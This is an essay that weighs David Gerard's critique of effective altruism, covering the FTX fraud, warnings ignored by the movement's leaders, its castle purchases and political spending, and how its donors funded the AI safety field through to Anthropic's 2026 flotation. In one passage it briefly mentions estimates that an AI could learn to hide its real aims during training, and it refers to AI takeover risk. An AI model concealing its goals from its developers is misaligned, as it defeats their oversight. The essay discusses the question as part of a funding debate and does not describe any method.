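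Willingness to take risks explains why someone would bet his whole fortune, but not why he would secretly bet other people's. To do that, he also had to think lying to them was acceptable, so Ellison's remark about rules matters more than the coin flip. And if Alameda was drawing on customers' funds from the day FTX opened, the theft was how the business worked rather than one desperate gamble at the end.

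Gerard's view that FTX was a typical crypto company explains this more simply. Bankman-Fried had also been surprisingly open about the industry. *Cryptocurrency is not all bad. We should stay away from it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an April 2022 interview in which he described people pouring money into a token. The interviewer observed that the token had at no point seemed to serve any economic purpose, and Bankman-Fried replied that this was "a pretty reasonable response" with a "depressing amount of validity". Any effective altruist who heard that had a reason to wonder where the movement's money was coming from.

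The simple account, in which the philosophy was only a cover, also has a gap, because Bankman-Fried adopted the philosophy before he had anything to cover up. The most likely explanation combines the two accounts. He went into crypto to make money for good causes, in an industry where misusing deposits was easy, and he had persuaded himself that the usual rules did not apply to him.

### What had the leaders heard?

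The 2018 warnings were about Alameda and about Bankman-Fried's character, as FTX did not open until 2019. Gerard cites a report by the news site Semafor that the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism reviewed allegations of unethical business practices against Bankman-Fried in 2018 and took no action.

According to a later Time magazine report, summarised by Morris (2023) in an opinion piece for the crypto news site CoinDesk, people warned the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried was a liar who behaved improperly with subordinates, and Alameda staff formally tried to push him out. Some leaders reportedly threatened those who raised the alarm, and MacAskill went on praising Bankman-Fried in public. Morris says the leaders "covered for" him. That goes further than the facts Morris lists, because the leaders may have taken the dispute, including the departure of half the staff, for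 a quarrel between business partners.

*Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* concludes, more fairly, that the leaders had no way to know that FTX would collapse but had "every incentive to ignore warnings". That incentive is the strongest part of the case against them, and it fits Gerard's diagnosis well. Affinity fraud depends on people not asking questions that outsiders normally would. People who have known a donor for years, and whose projects he funds, may not ask why his former colleagues thought he was dishonest.

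### "Doing bad to do good"

Gerard ends his essay by suggesting, in a sarcastic heading, that "doing bad to do good" will become an excuse for doing the bad thing for money. He writes that every atrocity in history "was justified as being for the greater good". He presents effective altruists as people who would rather reason everything out from first principles than read what earlier thinkers had learned.

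This is hard to reconcile with the claim of affinity fraud. If Bankman-Fried was a con man who borrowed the movement's language, its ideas are about as much to blame as the Bible is when a swindler defrauds a church. If the ideas led him to steal, he was following the movement more than conning it, and its members were not simply his victims. Gerard could answer that the word "excuse" covers both cases, because a doctrine that excuses harm done for good ends is convenient to thieves whether or not they believe it. He could also say that the ordinary members were victims while the leaders were to blame. Both answers are reasonable, but he doesn't spell out either.

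MacAskill rejected the charge within days of the collapse. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that if there had been fraud, those responsible had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also said he had resigned as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, and did not know which was stronger, his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried or his "sadness and self-hatred" for falling for the deception.

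He had a point, since he and other leading effective altruists had argued in print that people should not do serious harm for a greater good. But written principles are weak protection when members also learn to distrust moral rules that they can't justify by results. He also did not address the 2018 complaints in his statement, which were not yet public.

The movement's later attempts to examine itself were patchy. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud, but the charity did not publish the full report. On the forum, the review *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to...* argued that members needed to understand their part in the crime for "basic reasons of integrity and accountability", not for public relations. It listed three next steps and marked one as not done. Others complained that nobody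 had investigated the movement as a whole.

Gerard also mentions that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures in January 2023. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity after the collapse. That clears them of mishandling the crisis, but whether the leaders should have trusted Bankman-Fried in the first place is a separate question.

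### Who paid for the castles?

Gerard writes that the movement's leaders "spent the FTX money on a castle or two". He illustrates the essay with a photograph of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought for about £15 million in 2022 as a conference venue. Open Philanthropy, not FTX, paid for it, so the money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

The other castle is Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech Republic that was to host rationalist summer schools and similar events. Gerard cites the news site of Czech public radio, and FTX's foundation does appear to have paid for the chateau. In December 2022, he and Castor predicted that FTX's bankruptcy estate would claw back the money for both castles. They were wrong about the more famous one, because FTX hadn't bought it and the estate could hardly recover money for it.

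Buying Wytham, even if it was wasteful, had nothing to do with the theft of FTX customers' deposits. The purchase is still a fair target for ridicule, because a movement that compares charities by lives saved per dollar should expect questions about a £15 million house. Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024.

### Was the pandemic PAC really about crypto?

Gerard calls Protect Our Future, a political action committee, the main public vehicle for Bankman-Fried's political donations. Its declared purpose was to prevent pandemics, but Gerard says it actually tried to "parachute pro-crypto candidates into safe Democratic seats". He takes this from an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, which he offers as proof that the movement is "occasionally capable of introspection".

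Bankman-Fried had a motive, since he was lobbying Congress over crypto regulation in the same year. But a candidate's friendliness to crypto does not show why the PAC chose that candidate. The preference for safe seats does not show this either, because a donor with any agenda gets the most for his money in a primary that decides the election. The PAC's largest expense is evidence against a crypto agenda. It spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, who lost his primary in Oregon. Flynn was an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy and campaigned on preventing pandemics.

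Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran a related lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics. It asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for pandemic preparedness and, when that failed, for more money for BARDA, the US agency that funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, which is sceptical of longtermism, calls the original proposal good on its merits. A pure front for the crypto industry would have had little reason to put so much work into it. Bankman-Fried probably wanted both to prepare for pandemics and to help the crypto industry. He paid for both partly with his customers' money, since the appeals court listed political contributions among the things he spent it on.

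## Has effective altruist money shaped the AI safety field as Gerard says?

Gerard's claims about who funds AI safety are easier to check than his claims about ideas, because donors and bankruptcy courts leave records. In his February 2023 essay, Gerard writes that the investor Peter Thiel "substantially" funded MIRI until 2016, and that its largest individual donor in recent years was Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He calls Ben Delo of the crypto exchange BitMEX "a huge fan". He says FTX gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. He also says the AI wing kept its hold on effective altruism by doing the "organisational heavy lifting", which made its ideas hard to dismiss as ridiculous.

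Four months later he extended the charge to the wider field. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had just published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Crypto collapse?*, Castor and Gerard (2023) reported that the Center got about 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. They concluded that the statement came from "the same small group of tech funders", and that these funders wanted people to worry about science fiction instead of the damage their AI businesses do.

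### MIRI's donors

Thiel's foundation gave MIRI about $1.6 million altogether. MIRI often spent less than a million dollars a year at the time, so "substantially" is fair.

Gerard is wrong about Buterin, though the mistake doesn't weaken his argument. He links to a May 2021 announcement in which MIRI thanked Buterin for about $4.4 million and reported $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, who also gave in cryptocurrency.

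He also leaves out Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI more than $10 million by 2020. The largest grant was $7.7 million over two years, about $1.5 million of it from Delo. MIRI therefore relied on both crypto fortunes and the movement's main grantmaker.

None of this shows that the donors influenced MIRI's work, and Thiel's money evidently didn't bring MIRI around to his views. He has since turned against the people he funded. In lectures in 2025, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person the Antichrist might be, because Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development.

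### Lightcone and the organising

FTX did pay Lightcone, as Gerard says. He took this from a list of grant recipients posted by Émile Torres, a former effective altruist who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics. Gerard mocks Lightcone for thinking it can save humanity "by writing and hosting LessWrong's forum software". He leaves out a good deal of Lightcone's work, which also included running offices for AI safety researchers and turning a Berkeley hotel into a conference venue.

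Gerard warned in the same essay that John Jay Ray III, the lawyer in charge of the bankrupt FTX, would try to recover the charitable donations. This was a better prediction than the one about Wytham Abbey. Ray's team demanded nearly $5 million back from Lightcone, which eventually settled. The *Guardian* reported the demand in June 2024, in an article that Gerard says he helped with, but the figure came from FTX's bankruptcy estate rather than from him.

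Gerard's claim about organising is half right. Longtermists did much of it, but they were the Oxford longtermists, not Yudkowsky's circle. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history of the movement, credits the launch of the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2012 to Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson, none of whom came from MIRI or LessWrong's staff. Gerard could have cited the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on software written by LessWrong's programmers, whom he ridicules. The forum hosts much of the movement's internal argument, including complaints about the AI wing.

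More recently, organisers have been leaving effective altruism for AI safety. MacAskill writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruist groups on university campuses, and that the movement can seem to be "getting eaten" by the newer field. A member complains in *The soul of EA is in trouble* that many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. The same member thinks that making advanced AI go well is practically all that matters at the most prominent organisations. Gerard wanted the AI faction out of effective altruism, and much of it now seems to be leaving voluntarily, along with staff and student groups.

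### FTX's grants and its stake in Anthropic

The Future Fund reported $132 million in 262 grants, averaging about $500,000 each. It paid for work on pandemics and other longtermist causes as well as AI, so only part of that sum went to AI safety. When FTX collapsed, many grantees lost money they had been promised or worried about having to return what they had already spent.

FTX paid about $500 million for roughly 8% of Anthropic, nearly four times the reported total of the Future Fund's grants and a hundred times what the estate wanted from Lightcone. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. That was a good return at the time, but Anthropic's valuation has since passed $1 trillion, and at that valuation 1% of the company is worth $10 billion.

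Gerard doesn't mention the stake in his February 2023 essay. The omission matters because he portrays AI safety money as supporting idle mathematicians, but the largest sum FTX spent in the name of careful AI helped build a leading AI developer.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms AI already does, had made that complaint in December 2022. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement's ideology was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems". Her criticism fits the Anthropic investment much better than Gerard's does.

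### Did the movement's money build the field?

Showing that it did requires knowing how much effective altruist donors gave and who else funded the field. The amount they gave is fairly well documented. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. That is roughly a tenth of what Open Philanthropy has given away, but it is a large sum for a small field. In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy. Gerard is therefore right about where the money for nonprofit research came from.

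The donors reply that hardly anyone else would have funded the work. In the mid-2010s, governments had no AI safety institutes, and few academic grantmakers wanted to fund research on machines that did not exist yet. If so, the movement did not take over a field that belonged to somebody else. But relying on one dominant funder is a weakness, however good the funder's intentions are. Researchers know that if Open Philanthropy turns them down, they may have nowhere else to apply.

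It is harder to say what would have happened without the movement. One commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the safety community did much to speed up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. AI companies have commercial reasons to understand their products, so they might have paid for it anyway. A reply compares companies' citation counts with their safety ratings. That comparison could show which companies do more of this work now, but not whether they would have started later without outside pressure. I guess the movement's money mattered most before about 2020, when a few dozen salaries covered a large part of the field.

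Since then other funders have arrived. AlgorithmWatch notes that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on keeping superhuman AI safe, and that governments, companies, investors and philanthropists back the UK's Alignment Project. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy may still provide most of the charitable money, but charity now pays for a smaller share of the field's work.

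The newer funders are more independent of the movement's donations than of its people. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, went to work there in January 2025.

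Castor and Gerard missed these ties and relied on a weaker one. They wrote that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had "largely funded" Moskovitz's software company Asana. Altman led a $50 million investment round in 2016, but other investors put in considerably more.

### Did it choose the questions?

Whether effective altruist money shaped the field depends on what researchers would have studied with other funding, which nobody can observe directly. The next best evidence is what funders say they were looking for. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) recalls that when he arrived in 2019, Open Philanthropy was setting up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its own priorities. He sums up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He later led the team, and left in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude.

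That is a very clear example of a funder choosing questions. It is also what a donor should do before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a speculative danger. But the people who checked the case for AI risk worked for an organisation that had already made AI risk a priority.

AlgorithmWatch sees the same tilt across the field, with money going to alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, for future superhuman systems. Castor and Gerard go further and say that talk of doom is an excuse to ignore climate change and bad working conditions. This assumes that the attention, and perhaps the money, would otherwise have gone to those problems. Some of it might have, because a foundation can fund research on how AI affects jobs as easily as research on alignment. But a mathematician at MIRI was never likely to become an expert on labour conditions, and a one-sentence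 statement did not take attention away from the Hollywood writers whose strike Castor and Gerard describe.

Still, the movement's money almost certainly steered the nonprofit part of the field. Money on that scale could hardly do anything else.

### Did it make the conclusions wrong?

This is Gerard's most serious charge and the one with the least evidence. He would need to show that researchers' conclusions follow their funding, or that their mistakes tend to suit the funders, and he shows neither. Castor and Gerard mostly argue from motive, suggesting that Altman plays up the danger of AI to win "a regulatory moat around his business". They accept that Yudkowsky is "completely sincere", so even by their account the idea that AI is dangerous did not begin as a sales pitch.

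Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers this kind of theory without naming Gerard. He argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority.

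AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy, so the survey is closer to the movement than Alexander's argument might suggest. A funder could influence the wording of the questions, but not very easily the answers of more than a thousand academics it does not pay. Worried researchers may, however, have been more willing to respond.

Open Philanthropy's own forecasts are also awkward for Gerard. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, estimated that AI able to transform the economy had an even chance of arriving by about 2050. Two years later she moved the date to about 2040. Her first estimate was, if anything, too late, whereas early forecasts should have erred towards alarm if the money had encouraged it.

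In 2023 Open Philanthropy also offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and most of the six winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than the funder thought. One winner estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would, by default, learn to hide its real aims during training. The funder picked the judges, and the $225,000 in prizes is very little beside $336 million, but the contest is still evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't want only one answer.

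Castor and Gerard's best argument in 2023 was about the technology rather than the money. They wrote that AI that could destroy humanity was "not impossible", but that existing systems were not "within a million miles of that", and they called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". If they were right, anyone who funded work on AI takeover was paying for a fantasy, whatever their motives. The argument is much weaker now that Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's own AI research, which is far more than "autocomplete" suggests.

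Gerard has since taken the same position in *Pivot to AI*, where he promises listeners "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble" every weekday. An April 2026 episode is about the Associated Press replacing journalists with AI. In 2023, he and Castor thought the real dangers were harm to workers and bad products, and he has followed these more closely than the finances of AI safety.

### Anthropic's flotation

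Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Nolan reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and then fell towards $1 trillion. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) points out that Anthropic now employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or at least sympathetic to the movement. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) had predicted "billions and billions of dollars" for the movement.

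Those predictions are plausible. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If one of them owned 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, that pledge would come to $8 billion, about 24 times the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributes to Open Philanthropy. But the co-founders have not promised all of it to AI safety or effective altruist causes, and pledges can go unpaid, as effective altruists learned from Bankman-Fried. The movement once relied heavily on money from Facebook and FTX, and may soon rely even more heavily on money from Anthropic.

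It would also change the conflict of interest, because donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would be paying people to say whether Anthropic is dangerous. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) mainly objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies and wants "humanists" to lead instead. He also thinks the movement is too open to letting AI systems decide humanity's future. In a later post, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says such a handover is a mainstream idea among effective altruists, and he does not believe Anthropic's chief executive, who recently denied supporting it.

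Williams and Gerard both distrust the movement's ties to rich technologists, but for opposite reasons. Gerard thinks the danger from AI is a story that distracts people from what the industry is doing, while Williams thinks the danger is real and that the movement can't be trusted to stop it.

His article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, which Castor and Gerard had called a group of Yudkowsky's "acolytes" living on Open Philanthropy's money. The magazine has also published an essay by the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction. Open Philanthropy's grants did not buy the Center's loyalty to effective altruism.

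Other old allies have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the flotation, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September. Anthropic answers that it wants to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

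*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and of lobbying for regulation that suits it. Castor and Gerard made similar claims about Altman in 2023. The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker, two well-known sceptics of AI doom. Soares's signature is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field is one small group of funders and their dependants.

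The Trump administration also attacks effective altruism, but for a different purpose than Gerard. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes a campaign in which the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the ideology "dangerous". The officials agree with Gerard that effective altruists spread exaggerated fears of AI. But they want to discredit those fears so that American companies can build AI faster and with fewer rules, whereas Gerard thinks the companies threaten workers and should face the rules they are trying to avoid. The campaign has not calmed the public so far. In a recent *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.
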